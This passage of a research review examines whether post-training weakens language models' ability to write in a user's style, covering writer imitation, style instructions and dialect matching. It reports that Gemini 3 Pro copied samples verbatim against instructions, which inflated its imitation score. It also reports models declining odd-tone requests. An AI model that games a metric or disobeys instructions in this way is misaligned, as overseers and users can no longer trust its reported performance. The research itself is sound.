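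When the model predicts the first output, it has only the description, so the best prediction spreads probability over everything that would fit. For later outputs, the best prediction also uses the earlier outputs to infer what this particular person tends to say. The researchers left the description out of a fifth of the training texts, which forced the model to rely on the earlier outputs.

The next tests used tasks from sources that were not in the training data. Compared with the base models, Spectrum Tuning lowered the loss on multiple-choice tasks in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy was unchanged in ten, better in three and worse in two. On free text, the loss was the same in 28 comparisons, lower in four and higher in one. The method therefore mostly keeps the base model's steerability. The tuned models' main advantage is that they are easier to use. Given only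 a description of what to produce, with no examples, they gave valid outputs more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 20% for the base models.

The tuned models were worse than ordinary chatbots at chat tasks and often failed to meet specific requirements such as "In five words". Given five emails, such a model might match their style but fail to keep a sixth one short when asked.

Sorensen and colleagues also applied Spectrum Tuning to post-trained models. Their average loss on free text was 30% higher than that of the models tuned from a base model before this tuning, and 5% higher afterwards. Part of this gain must come from correcting overconfidence. But as in the study by Dierking and colleagues, further training removed most of the deficit, so the post-trained models had probably not lost the underlying ability.

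### From values to prose style

There is some reason to expect the same pattern in prose. In Dierking and colleagues' experiment, a habit the models learned from multiple-choice questions spread to written answers and new topics. The reward formula also works the same way whether answers differ in values or style.

But writing in a style is harder than choosing between two answers. The value questions came with both answers, and the instruction named the principle to follow. A model given five of a user's emails has to infer their style and then keep to it through hundreds of choices of words and punctuation. It might easily pick the user's email out of a pair and still be unable to write one like it. Loss of steerability could therefore be worse in prose than in the value experiments.

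The effect could also be milder in chatbots. Developers train them on requests for poems, formal letters and text messages, and raters can mark down an answer in the wrong style. Dierking and colleagues' models never saw a training example that rewarded them for taking the other side, which corresponds to the case in the earlier table of plain and polished emails where following a request earns no credit. Laubrock's results on negated statements also suggest that the training examples matter, since post-training helped with a task included in its data. Requests to write like a particular private person are probably much rarer in training data than requests for a formal letter, so a model could remain good at formal letters but become poor at imitating a particular person.

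The nearest evidence from prose is the continuation test in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*. Most post-trained models drifted from the writer's style despite an instruction to keep it, while a base model without the instruction stayed closest. We would expect this if post-training had reduced steerability. But the result does not show how much the instruction changed the post-trained models' writing. Their default style may be even further from the writer's, in which case they partly followed the instruction.

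*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tests writing and judging separately, using checkpoints from each stage of post-training for OLMo 2 and Zephyr. It measured how predictable the models' stories were by the average surprise per token for a base model from the other family. Instruction tuning lowered this surprise by 9% for OLMo 2 and 25% for Zephyr, and later stages hardly changed it. When the models judged stories, however, their preference for predictable writing barely changed. In the value experiments, by contrast, recognising and complying had declined together. If the story results extend to individual style, a post-trained model may still be able to tell that its draft sounds nothing like the user. This is a guess, because preferences in stories are only loosely related to that skill.

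### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures whether post-training reduces a model's ability to write in a requested style when the content is held constant. Sorensen and colleagues leave even the stage-by-stage comparison on their own tasks to later work. Researchers could test this directly with the OLMo 3 checkpoints. They would give each checkpoint the facts for a new email, once alone and once with five emails by the same person. Both prompts would be plain text that a base model can continue. The researchers would then measure each draft's distance to that person's writing, to the model's default and to other people's writing. If the five emails had less effect on the drafts from one stage to the next, that would indicate a loss of steerability.

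A recognition test would use the same five emails, plus two versions of a sixth with the same content, one written by the person and one by someone else. Since a base model may not answer a question about them, the researchers could compare how much probability each checkpoint gives to the two versions, after correcting for how probable each is without the five emails. They could also train a probe to detect the person's style in the model's internal activity. If the probe detected the style but the model didn't favor the person's version, the model would have the information without using it. If the model favored the right version but still wrote drafts that didn't match the person's style, its difficulty would be in producing the style rather than recognizing it.

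Each stage of OLMo 3's training changes many things at once, so the researchers would then have to vary the training themselves. They could train one copy of a base model only on polished emails, and another on the same emails plus requests for other styles, answered in those styles. If both copies wrote polished emails by default but only the second responded to the five samples, the first copy's failure would be due to the missing requests. A developer could then keep the default voice and still let users choose another.

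## Whether models can imitate an individual writer from samples

Researchers have often given a post-trained model samples of a person's writing, asked for a new text in the same style and measured how close it came. They rarely give the same samples to a base model, so a failure shows that prompting did not work, but not that post-training caused the failure.

### News and email compared with blogs and forums

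In the largest of these studies, Wang and colleagues gave six models a content summary and five randomly chosen samples of a person's writing. Each model wrote more than 40,000 texts imitating 400 real people: 50 news reporters, 150 Enron employees, 100 Reddit users and 100 bloggers. Four of the models also wrote from the summary alone, which shows how much the samples added.

The researchers scored the drafts using authorship attribution, verification against the original text, the AI-text detector GPTZero, and a profile of each writer's measurable habits, such as punctuation and types of word. The attribution model listed the five most likely writers of each draft.

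All six models did better on news and email than on forums and blogs. With samples, the verification model accepted at least 94% of their news articles and 95% of their emails, but only 50% to 66% of their forum posts and 17% to 21% of their blog posts. These rates partly reflect content, because each draft covers the same events as the original. The attribution results show more clearly what the samples contributed. The table shows how often the imitated writer was among the five most likely authors of texts generated by Gemini 2.0 Flash.

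| | Summary only | Summary and five samples | Person's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 88% | 92% | 95% |
| Emails | 29% | 60% | 80% |
| Blog posts | 20% | 44% | 96% |
| Forum posts | 19% | 36% | 90% |

The samples closed about 60% of the gap between the first and last columns for news and emails, but only 33% for blog posts and 23% for forum posts. So the difference between formal and informal writing remains after allowing for content. The news result is weak evidence about style, though, because the gap was very small to begin with. Reporters tend to stick to their own subjects, so a summary is usually enough to identify them.

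Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results on blogs and forums to the variety of informal writing. A strong default voice would produce the same pattern. Office emails and news reports are already fairly close to the way chatbots write, so a model has to change its style less to imitate them than to imitate a chatty blog post.

Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, found a similar ordering but much less success. They had GPT-4o rewrite a text in another person's style, using samples of that person's emails, text messages or tweets. They then compared the result with the person's known writing using six verification methods from forensic linguistics. Each method produced a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive when the evidence favours a single author and negative when it favours two. Most of the ratios were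 negative. They were closest to zero for emails and furthest below it for tweets.

Content probably explains the contrast with the 96% acceptance rate for emails in the other study. In that study, the verifier compared each draft with the same email that the summary described. Zeng and Nini used a single source text for every target within a genre, so a shared subject could not help, and their emails had no greetings or signatures to copy. Their design may instead understate how well GPT-4o imitates a writer, because a rewritten text can keep some habits of the person who wrote the source. Those habits would count against the match even if GPT-4o had added none of its own.

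None of the four approaches Zeng and Nini tried was consistently better than the others. They ranged from a one-sentence request to a procedure in which GPT-4o made plans, wrote several drafts and voted on them. This result suggests that the email user would gain little from describing the task more carefully.

### Why drafts can differ by author and still sound like a model

*PersonalBench*, published in August 2026, compares imitations with two human baselines. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 wrote posts imitating 50 bloggers, five per blogger under each of four conditions. The scores below are LUAR similarities (one minus the cosine distance), so higher scores mean closer matches.

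| What the model received, besides a content summary | Similarity to the blogger's own posts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.484 |
| Five sample posts | 0.508 |
| A written description of the blogger's style | 0.502 |
| Samples, other bloggers' posts to avoid resembling, and style statistics | 0.494 |
| *Posts by a different blogger* | 0.626 |
| *Other posts by the same blogger* | 0.756 |

Giving the model five samples of a blogger's writing closed only 9% of the gap between its unaided drafts and the blogger's own writing, and the differences among the four conditions were within the margin of error. Every draft resembled its target blogger's writing less than a randomly chosen blogger's writing did.

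Yet the drafts varied with the target blogger. LUAR distinguished pairs of drafts meant for the same blogger from pairs meant for different bloggers with an AUC of 0.918. A simplified example with invented figures shows how both results can be true.

| | "but" per 1,000 words | Participial phrases per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 9 | 10 |
| Second person | 3 | 10 |
| Draft for the first person | 7 | 30 |
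| Draft for the second person | 5 | 30 |

If the model's drafts for these two people always look like this, counting "but" is enough to match each draft to the right person. The first person's draft is also slightly closer to that person (a straight-line distance of 20.1) than to the second (20.4). But the two people are only 6 apart, and both drafts are much further than that from either person. The model adjusted its use of "but" to the samples and kept its own habit on the other feature, which accounts for most of the distance.

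*PersonalBench* also found that model drafts written for different bloggers were more alike than the bloggers' own writing, with an average similarity of 0.858 compared with 0.626 between two real bloggers. The drafts were only slightly more similar to the blogger they were meant to imitate (0.497) than to a different one (0.459).

Some of this variation by target must come from subject matter, because the summaries describe each blogger's own posts. A blogger who writes about religion gets five drafts about religion. Drafts written without any information about the blogger's style scored 0.484 with the right blogger, above the 0.459 average for wrong ones. The samples may therefore have changed the style even less than the AUC of 0.918 suggests.

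Two problems besides the model's voice could also push all the drafts below the human baselines. First, a summary could leave out the form of the original post. One blogger marked an anniversary by listing links to year-old posts, but the summary mentioned only a look back at old entries. The model wrote a reflective essay, which would look unlike the blogger's post whatever voice it used. Second, LUAR's training data included no machine-written text.

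A second model, GLM-4 32B, varied more between conditions, from 0.417 to 0.576, but stayed below 0.626. The models were small and compressed to run on a single computer, and the blog posts date from 1999 to 2004.

Larger commercial models gave similar results on a different kind of writing. In a study published in November 2026, Gupta and Ishihara had six models write product reviews in the style of 100 Amazon customers. For four of the six, the average LUAR distance between the model's reviews and the target's samples was between 0.45 and 0.53, compared with 0.371 between reviews by two different people.

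This can make imitations easier to reject than other people's writing. Zeng and Nini found that LUAR correctly rejected GPT-4o's imitation emails 69% more often than it rejected real emails by the wrong person. An increase that large is possible only if LUAR did poorly on the real emails, correctly rejecting at most about 59% of them. It may have rejected GPT-4o's emails because they showed signs of machine writing, rather than because they lacked the target's habits.

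Zeng and Nini suggest that one such sign is too much variety. People reuse favourite words and phrases, but GPT-4o's imitations had a wider vocabulary and less repetition than the targets' own texts in all three genres. A method that looks for recurring strings of characters also improved by 40% on the emails. This extra variety is compatible with the loss of variety that post-training causes elsewhere, because a model can use many different words within each text and still write every text in the same way.

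Each model also kept habits of its own. Gupta and Ishihara trained a classifier to identify a review's writer as a person or one of the six models, and it was right 87% of the time even though the models were imitating 100 different people. Simple word counts worked as well as LUAR. Some of these habits may be trivial, however. The list of the most useful words includes "I've", "it's" and "don't" twice each, presumably once with a straight apostrophe and once with a curly one, a difference a user could remove with a search and replace.

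### High scores that do not mean good imitation

One of the six commercial models appeared to imitate writers much better than the rest. Gupta and Ishihara counted an imitation as successful if its LUAR distance from the samples was below 0.2648. They had set this same-author threshold using pairs of customers' reviews, averaging over ten random selections of pairs.

Each model received three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in total, and wrote a new review of a different type of product. The researchers used a short prompt and a more detailed one that prohibited copying, and collected 400 reviews per model. The last two columns show results for the detailed prompt.

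| | Passed, both prompts | Average distance to samples | Sentences copied exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 0.30 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 0.37 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 0.53 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0% | 0.45 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0.45 | 3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0.48 | 47 |

Gemini's success came largely from copying. It copied more than three sentences per review word for word, although it was instructed not to, and reused others with a detail changed. In one case it replaced the brand of fitness tracker the reviewer had named with "the developers". LUAR distance does not separate similar style from copied sentences, so copying lowers it.

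Some reuse is part of a person's style. The researchers compared one half of each reviewer's samples with the other half and found 58 exact repetitions. The other five models copied fewer than 58 sentences, so under the detailed prompt they may have avoided stock phrases that the reviewer would have reused. But 690 is far more than natural repetition would explain.

The pass rates are probably inflated even apart from the copying. The researchers chose the 100 most consistent of 2,144 customers, and consistent writers were significantly easier for five of the six models to imitate. The chosen customers' own reviews were on average 0.131 apart, but a draft could pass at twice that distance. Writers with unusual styles were not reliably harder or easier to imitate.

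The tests took place in December 2025 and January 2026, and developers have since replaced these models. Gupta and Ishihara describe their results as a snapshot. A newer model might imitate people much better, or it might just copy the samples more skilfully. To tell which, researchers would have to measure how much its writing overlaps with the samples.

A prompt can also inflate imitation scores by including the writer's own words. In an early version of *PersonalBench*, the prompt included the first sentence of the blogger's real post. A language model judged that 50% of the drafts could be by the blogger, even though the writing model had received no samples. When a neutral summary replaced the sentence, the figure fell to 22%.

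The judge was also an unreliable measure of how closely a draft resembled a blogger's writing. It read ten posts by each blogger, named five stylistic traits and checked drafts for them. Drafts based on a written style description had 54% of the traits, while the blogger's own unseen posts had only 43%. The drafts scored higher because the description also came from a language model asked to pick out striking features, so they displayed in full what the judge was likely to look for. A blogger who often uses sarcasm will still write some posts without any.

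The judge also chose traits inconsistently. When it repeated the exercise for ten bloggers, the overlap between its lists averaged 0.22, where 1 means identical lists. When asked directly whether two posts could be by the same person, the judge answered yes for 30% of pairs of real posts by the same blogger and for 36% of the drafts written from samples, contrasts and statistics.

The scores disagree, which is unsurprising given how different the instruments are. Across the 1,000 drafts, LUAR similarity had a correlation of 0.013 with the share of traits and 0.026 with similarity in the use of function words. These figures somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because LUAR is unreliable on a single short post and all the drafts fell in a narrow range, both of which push correlations towards zero. Still, researchers can't substitute one of these scores for another.

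### Missing information, refusal and faulty measures

The argument about user intent requires ruling out other explanations for failed imitation, most obviously that a few samples contain too little information. LUAR could distinguish the bloggers in *PersonalBench* very well from five posts each, so the posts did contain evidence of their style. Wang and colleagues also varied the number of samples from two to ten and found little change in any of their four measures. If the models had only needed more evidence, ten samples should have helped noticeably more than two.

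The choice of samples mattered more than their number. When Wang and colleagues picked emails on the same topic as the one to be written, the share of drafts that had the writer being imitated among the five likeliest authors fell from 69% to 36%. They suggest that samples on one topic show less of a writer's range. A user who wants an email about a boiler may therefore get a worse imitation by supplying five old emails about the boiler than by supplying five picked at random.

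Tests with famous authors can also help show whether models fail to imitate a writer because they lack information about the writer's style. A model can learn a private person's style only from the samples, but its pretraining data probably includes Ernest Hemingway's and Mary Shelley's books and a great deal of commentary on them. Zeng and Nini point out that success with famous authors is hard to interpret because the model may be remembering passages. Failure is more informative because missing information is unlikely to explain it.

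GPT-4o failed in important respects when it wrote short stories in the style of Ernest Hemingway and Mary Shelley, with a 15,000-word excerpt from *The Old Man and the Sea* or *Frankenstein* in the prompt. Its Hemingway imitations averaged 13 words per sentence, close to the novel's 14. But Shelley uses a more varied vocabulary than Hemingway, and GPT-4o's imitations of her used a less varied one than its imitations of him. A program that grouped the texts by their 1,000 most frequent words separated the imitations from the originals, though the imitations were closer to the originals when the prompt included an excerpt than when it gave only the author's name. Some separation was likely anyway, because a short modern story differs from a novel in ways other than the author's style.

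Gupta and Ishihara left out Perplexity, an AI search service, because it kept refusing the task. The six models in their results all wrote the reviews, so refusal explains very little about any bland drafts.

A faulty measure is harder to rule out, because LUAR and the detectors may respond to details that no reader would notice. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using acquaintances as judges. The judges chatted by text for three minutes with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person, then guessed which it was. The study included 114 judges and 12 people for the models to imitate. Each prompted model had a sample chat of 15 to 38 messages and access to information from the person's message history.

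| | Judged to be the real person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% |
| o1 | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% |
| The real person | 71% |

The judges mistook the real person for a machine almost three times in ten, but they identified the models as machines much more often. Shi and colleagues describe the typical model reply as too polished and too enthusiastic, even when it included the right personal details. Claude did best because it copied more of the person's abbreviations, casual phrases and emojis.

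A chat also tests memory and the ability to keep a conversation going, so style was not the only clue. But the models did badly even on topics that required little personal knowledge, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. On a scale from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human), their average ratings on these topics were between 1.8 and 2.8, compared with 4.4 for the real people. At least for these models from 2024, friends and relatives can notice the gap that the automatic measures report, though a newer model might do better.

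### Passing as human and matching one person

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, included base models, which the other studies lack. They had nine open models reply to posts on X, Reddit and Bluesky as particular users would. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the models' replies from real users' messages. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and lower accuracy means the model is harder to tell from people.

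When the models received only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model. It was least accurate on the base versions of Llama and Mistral and on Apertus, which the study also counts as a model without instruction tuning. Adding ten of the user's earlier replies to the prompt generally lowered its accuracy by 2 to 6 points, and adding relevant posts from the user's history lowered it by another 2 to 10. Under the best conditions for each model, the base models were still the hardest to detect in nearly every comparison, with classifier accuracy mostly between 75% and 85%.

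Post-training seems to explain why the base models' replies were harder to detect. The comparison included both the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and two closely related versions of Mistral 7B. Size does not explain the difference, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model was no harder to detect than the small ones. Irrelevant replies don't seem to explain it either. When the models were given only the user description, all nine produced replies that were about equally similar in meaning to what the user had written.

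The difference between base and post-trained models narrowed as the prompts improved. Pagan and colleagues report that post-trained models gained more from the additions to the prompts, although some of that gain came from fine-tuning and these models had more room to improve. Samples still made nearly all the models less detectable, which is more consistent with a strong default voice that samples can weaken than with a complete loss of the ability to adapt.

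However, the classifier did not measure whether a reply sounded like the user the model was imitating. Its human examples came from all the users on a platform, so a reply counted as human if it sounded like any of them. A base model that writes like an average person on X would do well on this test even if it learned nothing from the ten sample replies.

Making a model's text seem more human can conflict with making it resemble a particular person's writing. In a follow-up test, Wang and colleagues gave models samples about as long as the text to be written. On forum posts, the share of drafts that GPTZero classified as human rose from 11% to 52%, but the share that was closer to the target writer's profile of habits than to other people's fell from 72% to 57%.

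How human a reply sounds also has little to do with how closely it matches what a person would say. Pagan and colleagues had each model write 20 replies to the same post, then picked the one that looked most human and the one closest in meaning to the user's real reply. These were the same reply 5% to 10% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance.

### Which results implicate post-training

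These studies show that a handful of samples in a prompt did not make the models of 2024 and 2025 write like a particular private person, except partly in formal genres or by copying. Most of them can't show whether post-training is the cause, because they tested only post-trained models. Models without post-training might also be unable to imitate a stranger from five texts.

*PersonalBench* suggests that the model's style is built into its architecture, but its experiment doesn't test this, and the results from Pagan and colleagues are evidence against it. The base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B have the same architecture, yet one was easier to detect than the other.

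The evidence that post-training is at fault concerns the machine-like style that drafts for different people share. Using detectors, Anand and colleagues found that post-trained models sound less human than base models when both continue a text. Some of this difference remains when both have samples of a real user's writing. The similarity scores in *PersonalBench* suggest that the shared style also makes up most of the distance between a draft and its target. If so, post-training is probably responsible for much of the failure to match individuals too. This is an inference from two different kinds of measurement on different models, and none of these studies tested it directly.

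Testing whether post-training weakens a model's ability to imitate a writer would take little compute. Qwen 3 32B has no public base version, but researchers could repeat the blog experiment with the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, giving the base model the five posts as text to continue. If the base model's drafts scored about 0.5, like the post-trained Qwen's, post-training would not be the main problem. A score near 0.63 would mean that the base model sounded like some other blogger, so post-training had added the machine-like style but had not removed an ability to imitate individuals. Only a score well above 0.63, with no copied sentences, would show that the base model could write like the person and that the post-trained version no longer did.

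## Whether models follow explicit requests about style

A user can also describe the style they want, so the model doesn't have to infer it from samples. If the email user asks for "two sentences, no greeting" and still gets three courteous paragraphs, the cause can't be a lack of information. The measured failure rate depends on the kind of request and on how strictly researchers score the reply.

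### Four ways of indicating a style

| What the user gives | Example | Usual way of scoring the reply |
|---|---|---|
| A checkable rule | "No em dashes" | A program counts violations |
| A named style | "Be informal" | Another model sorts the reply into categories, or compares it with a reply written without the instruction |
| A described voice | "Write like someone who is fed up and typing on a phone" | A judge, or the distance to texts in that voice |
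| An unstated cue | The user writes "colour" and "cancelled" | Replies to this user compared with replies to someone who writes "color" and "canceled" |

Checkable rules are the easiest requests to score, and IFEval, a widely used benchmark, consists of such rules about format. Requests for a described voice are harder to score because there is rarely a correct text to compare the reply with. The requests in which Dong and colleagues specified the writer's age are an exception, because reading level gives a numerical target.

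In the last row, the user hasn't made an explicit request. Someone who writes "colour" may want British spelling in the reply or may not care, so answering with "color" is a much smaller failure than not following an instruction.

### How often models adopt a named style

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave six models pairs of prompts that differed only in one added instruction. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3.7-Max and Llama 3.3 70B. In 20 of the 340 pairs, the instruction asked for a style. All six models judged every reply without being told which model had written it, and each reply received the most common label from the five models that hadn't written it. A reply was a full match if it kept the requested style throughout, a partial match if it returned to the default in places, and no match if it was in the usual assistant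 style.

Every model adopted the requested style on at least 18 of the 20 prompts. When the prompt didn't ask for the style, no model used it on more than five. So these models generally follow clear requests for a style and are not limited to one voice, at least in short replies.

The result is weaker evidence of how thoroughly models comply. Jalal-Kamali reports a single adoption figure and does not separate full from partial matches, although many users complain about partial matches. The rubric is also lenient, because one sentence in the wrong style does not prevent a full match. A terse email that ends by inviting the landlord to reach out with any questions could therefore count as a full match. With only 20 prompts, 18 successes are compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 97%.

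A model can appear much less reliable when its writing is checked against an exact rule than when a judge rates how well it matches the requested style. Suppose an email has 50 places where a model might use an em dash, and the model avoids the dash 99% of the time at each one. Only about 60% of its emails will contain no em dashes, but a judge would rate nearly all of them a full match for "plain punctuation".

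Models complied far less often in another 100 pairs, where the added instruction called for a tone or emphasis that didn't suit the situation. For example, one instruction called for a playful, very cheerful message to a friend whose father has just died. The table shows how the models responded.

| | Complied fully | Complied but disowned the result | Declined and offered an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
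| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66 | 11 | 23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46 | 30 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41 | 17 | 41 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 26 | 13 | 61 |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 1 | 89 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 6 | 91 |

Llama also refused 11 times without offering an alternative. These are almost certainly "won't" failures, since a model that can write a cheerful birthday message can write a cheerful message of condolence. A test that counted only compliance would give Claude Opus 4.7 a very low score for steerability here, though the score would mostly reflect a disagreement about what the friend should receive. Newer models have since replaced these, and the balance between complying and declining may have changed.

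### Requests that change other traits

A model can adopt the requested style and also change something the user wanted to keep. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied this with the 12 style words, such as "friendly", "concise" and "expert", that they had found most often in published prompts for conversational agents. They collected replies from GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B with an instruction such as "be concise" and without any style word. Qwen3-8B then judged which of two replies showed a given trait more strongly. A win rate of 50% means the instruction made no difference to that trait.

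Most instructions had the intended effect, but the size of the effect varied greatly. When Qwen was told to be engaging, its replies beat the neutral ones on engagement 98% of the time, but when Llama was told to be efficient, its replies won on efficiency only 53% of the time.

Asking for one style could change other traits as much as the requested one. Averaged over the three models, replies to requests for concise writing won only 25.6% of comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness. The effect was weaker in the other direction, as replies to requests for expert writing won 42.5% of comparisons on conciseness. Qwen's polite replies lost slightly more often than they won on efficiency.

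The obvious remedy is to ask for both traits. The next table shows what happened when Cho and colleagues tried this with Llama.

| Llama told to be | Win rate on conciseness | Win rate on expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 81% | 28% |
| Expert | 48% | 71% |
| Concise and expert | 48% | 71% |

Adding "concise" to a prompt that already asked for "expert" did not change the scores, and reordering the two words did not fix this. Other combinations worked well. When Qwen was told to be both efficient and polite, its win rate rose from 44% to 64% on efficiency and from 70% to 98% on politeness.

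It isn't clear how much of this comes from the writing and how much from the judge. The judge, Qwen3-8B, is a small model that may treat longer replies as more expert regardless of content, and no one compared its verdicts with people's. A short reply also has less room to show knowledge, so human writers would face some of this trade-off too. But a plumber who texts "valve's stuck, don't touch it, there at 4" sounds both concise and expert. The results are stronger evidence that style instructions interact than that any particular pair of traits must conflict.

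Cho and colleagues recorded only the first reply in each conversation, and Jalal-Kamali's prompts were also single requests, so neither study tests whether a style lasts. There are two reasons to expect it to fade. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depends mainly on the latest message, so an instruction from 20 messages ago might have little effect. A model's earlier replies are also part of its input, so a reply that slips back into the default gives the next one an example to continue. But a run of replies in the requested style would reinforce that style in the same way. Researchers could test this by giving the instruction once, asking for 20 emails in a row and plotting each email's distance from the default. A control conversation would repeat the instruction with every request.

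### Matching a dialect without being asked

Post-training more clearly affects how models respond to unstated cues. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 287 requests for advice and similar help, then rewrote each in several kinds of English without changing its content. These included British and Australian English, African American English (AAE), Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore), and formal and informal versions of Standard English. They gave the requests to ten families of open models whose developers have released every stage of post-training.

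They scored the replies with a convergence ratio. For spelling, it works as follows:

1. Count the British spellings per 100 words in replies to the British requests, leaving out phrases copied from the request.
2. Subtract the rate in replies to the same requests in American English.
3. Divide by the difference between the two sets of requests.

If the British requests contain five British spellings per 100 words, the American requests contain none, and the replies differ by 0.3 per 100 words, the ratio is 0.06. A ratio of 0 means the user's spelling made no difference.

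The ratio was 0.171 for the OLMo 2 7B base model, 0.120 after instruction tuning, 0.058 after DPO, and 0.060 after reinforcement learning. Many replies contain hardly any words with two spellings, so even a reply in perfect British English could score well below 1, and the final ratio does not mean that the model uses British spelling 6% of the time. The fall of about two-thirds is more informative, as long as the replies at each stage offered roughly the same number of chances to use a British spelling.

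The prompt format matters here too. Kou and colleagues report that the same base model's ratio for informal language was 0.413 with the chat format, compared with 0.009 after DPO. But their main table gives only 0.023 for this base model, presumably with a plain prompt, so most of the apparent drop depends on which prompt the base model received. Comparing instruction tuning with DPO is safer because both models used the chat format. Compared with instruction tuning, DPO reduced the response to informal language in all ten families and to British spelling in nine.

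Formal requests were the exception, as they still received more formal replies, with a ratio of 0.141 for OLMo 2 7B after DPO. The model still responded to cues for formal prose but largely stopped responding to cues for less formal prose.

Nobody had asked the models to match anything, so none of this is disobedience. A base model may carry on the user's spelling simply because British text usually continues in British spelling, not to please the user. It has also never been taught to treat the user's message as coming from a different person.

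By default, OLMo 2 7B after DPO used AAE features at 0.009 of the rate found in authentic AAE text. When asked to reply in the user's variety, it used them at 0.567 of that rate. With the same request, Tülu 3 8B reached 0.588 and OLMo 3 7B reached 0.411. This is one of the clearest examples in prose of models keeping much of an ability despite a strong default. The rates measure only how often the features appear, not whether an AAE speaker would find the reply natural. Kou and colleagues also cite earlier work in which asking for imitation increased stereotyping, and they leave it to the speakers of each variety to decide whether a model should answer in it.

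The replies looked equally standard for everyone, but training had not treated all users alike. Kou and colleagues took pairs of replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in Standard English, and measured how much DPO changed the probability of each. After adjusting for how likely each reply already was, DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish in all ten families. The average difference was 0.020 natural-log units per token, which would change the odds by a factor of about seven over a 100-token reply. This finding is less secure than the fall in convergence, because the researchers chose the test after registering their plan. Under the registered analysis, the difference was clearly above zero in only two families.

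The models probably match users' dialect so little partly because they get almost no practice in training. Fewer than 1% of the prompts in the preference data for OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3 contained recognisable dialect. Kou and colleagues reran DPO on the smallest OLMo 2 model with extra pairs that rewarded replies in the user's dialect. Adding 20,000 pairs had no effect on dialect features that the pairs did not cover. Adding 60,000, a third of the data, increased matching, but the model also began to use dialect with people who wrote in Standard English. Pairs that penalised both too little and too much dialect increased matching without this side effect.

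Commercial chatbots respond to some cues more than these open models do. Across five commercial chatbots, the ratio ranged from 0.089 to 0.207 for British spelling and from 0.116 to 0.502 for Nigerian Pidgin, but it was at most 0.053 for informal language and 0.009 for AAE. Kou and colleagues also cite a study in which deployed chatbots matched their users' general style too closely. Both findings could be right, because that study measured style while Kou and colleagues counted the features that distinguish dialects.

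Base models are bad at following requests, which is another reason not to read a fall in matching after post-training as a fall in obedience. If the email user typed "reply in two sentences, no greeting" into a base model, it might continue with a third requirement instead of replying. Post-training makes the model treat such a sentence as an instruction, so it can leave a model more responsive to requests even if it becomes less responsive to hints.

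### ChatGPT and the em dash

In the best-known failure to follow a style rule, ChatGPT kept using em dashes after users had told it not to, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*. On 14 November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" when users put the rule in their custom instructions, which apply to all their conversations. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI confirmed the change in a post on Threads.

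Digital Trends warns that the fix works only through the settings, and that ChatGPT may still not comply when a user makes the same request in the chat. If so, a lost ability can't explain the remaining failures, because the model can avoid em dashes when its settings tell it to, and the same instruction has less effect in a chat message.

Altman's post gives no compliance rate, and a user can't easily check the claim by looking at a few replies. Freeburg's essays were generated with no instruction about punctuation. At the rates found in them, a 200-word email would contain about two em dashes from GPT-4.1 and 0.3 from the later GPT-5.4. If em dashes occur independently and emails resemble the essays, roughly three-quarters of GPT-5.4's emails would have none even without an instruction to avoid them, so a user who adds that instruction and gets a clean email learns very little. A tester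 would need more than 2,000 words from GPT-5.4 with no em dashes to have good evidence that the instruction was working.

A model that obeys a request to avoid em dashes may still not give users what they want. Digital Trends traces the complaint about em dashes to a feeling that they made ChatGPT's writing look bot-written. Replacing each one with a comma satisfies the request but leaves the courteous opening, the even paragraphs and the closing offer of help. Users often name the feature they notice most and hope the model will understand that they want the others changed too.

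### What the developers intend

OpenAI sets out how it intends its models to behave in its Model Spec. When it announced an earlier version, OpenAI described the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and said it could be adapted. That version also gave default guidance on formatting, such as when to use bullet points. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the revision of 29 October 2026 drops most of the detailed guidance and that style is now meant to adapt to what people prefer. Most of the other rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

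*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes two strengths of default. User-level principles hold until a user explicitly overrides them, while weaker guidelines can also give way to implicit evidence of what the user wants. If a person's messages are all short and blunt, the model may reasonably infer that they would like a blunt reply, but they would have to ask for a one-sided reply because objectivity is one of the stronger defaults. A new subsection of the spec covers how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform such inferences. Mowshowitz summarises its advice as adjusting to the user's history without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of the request.

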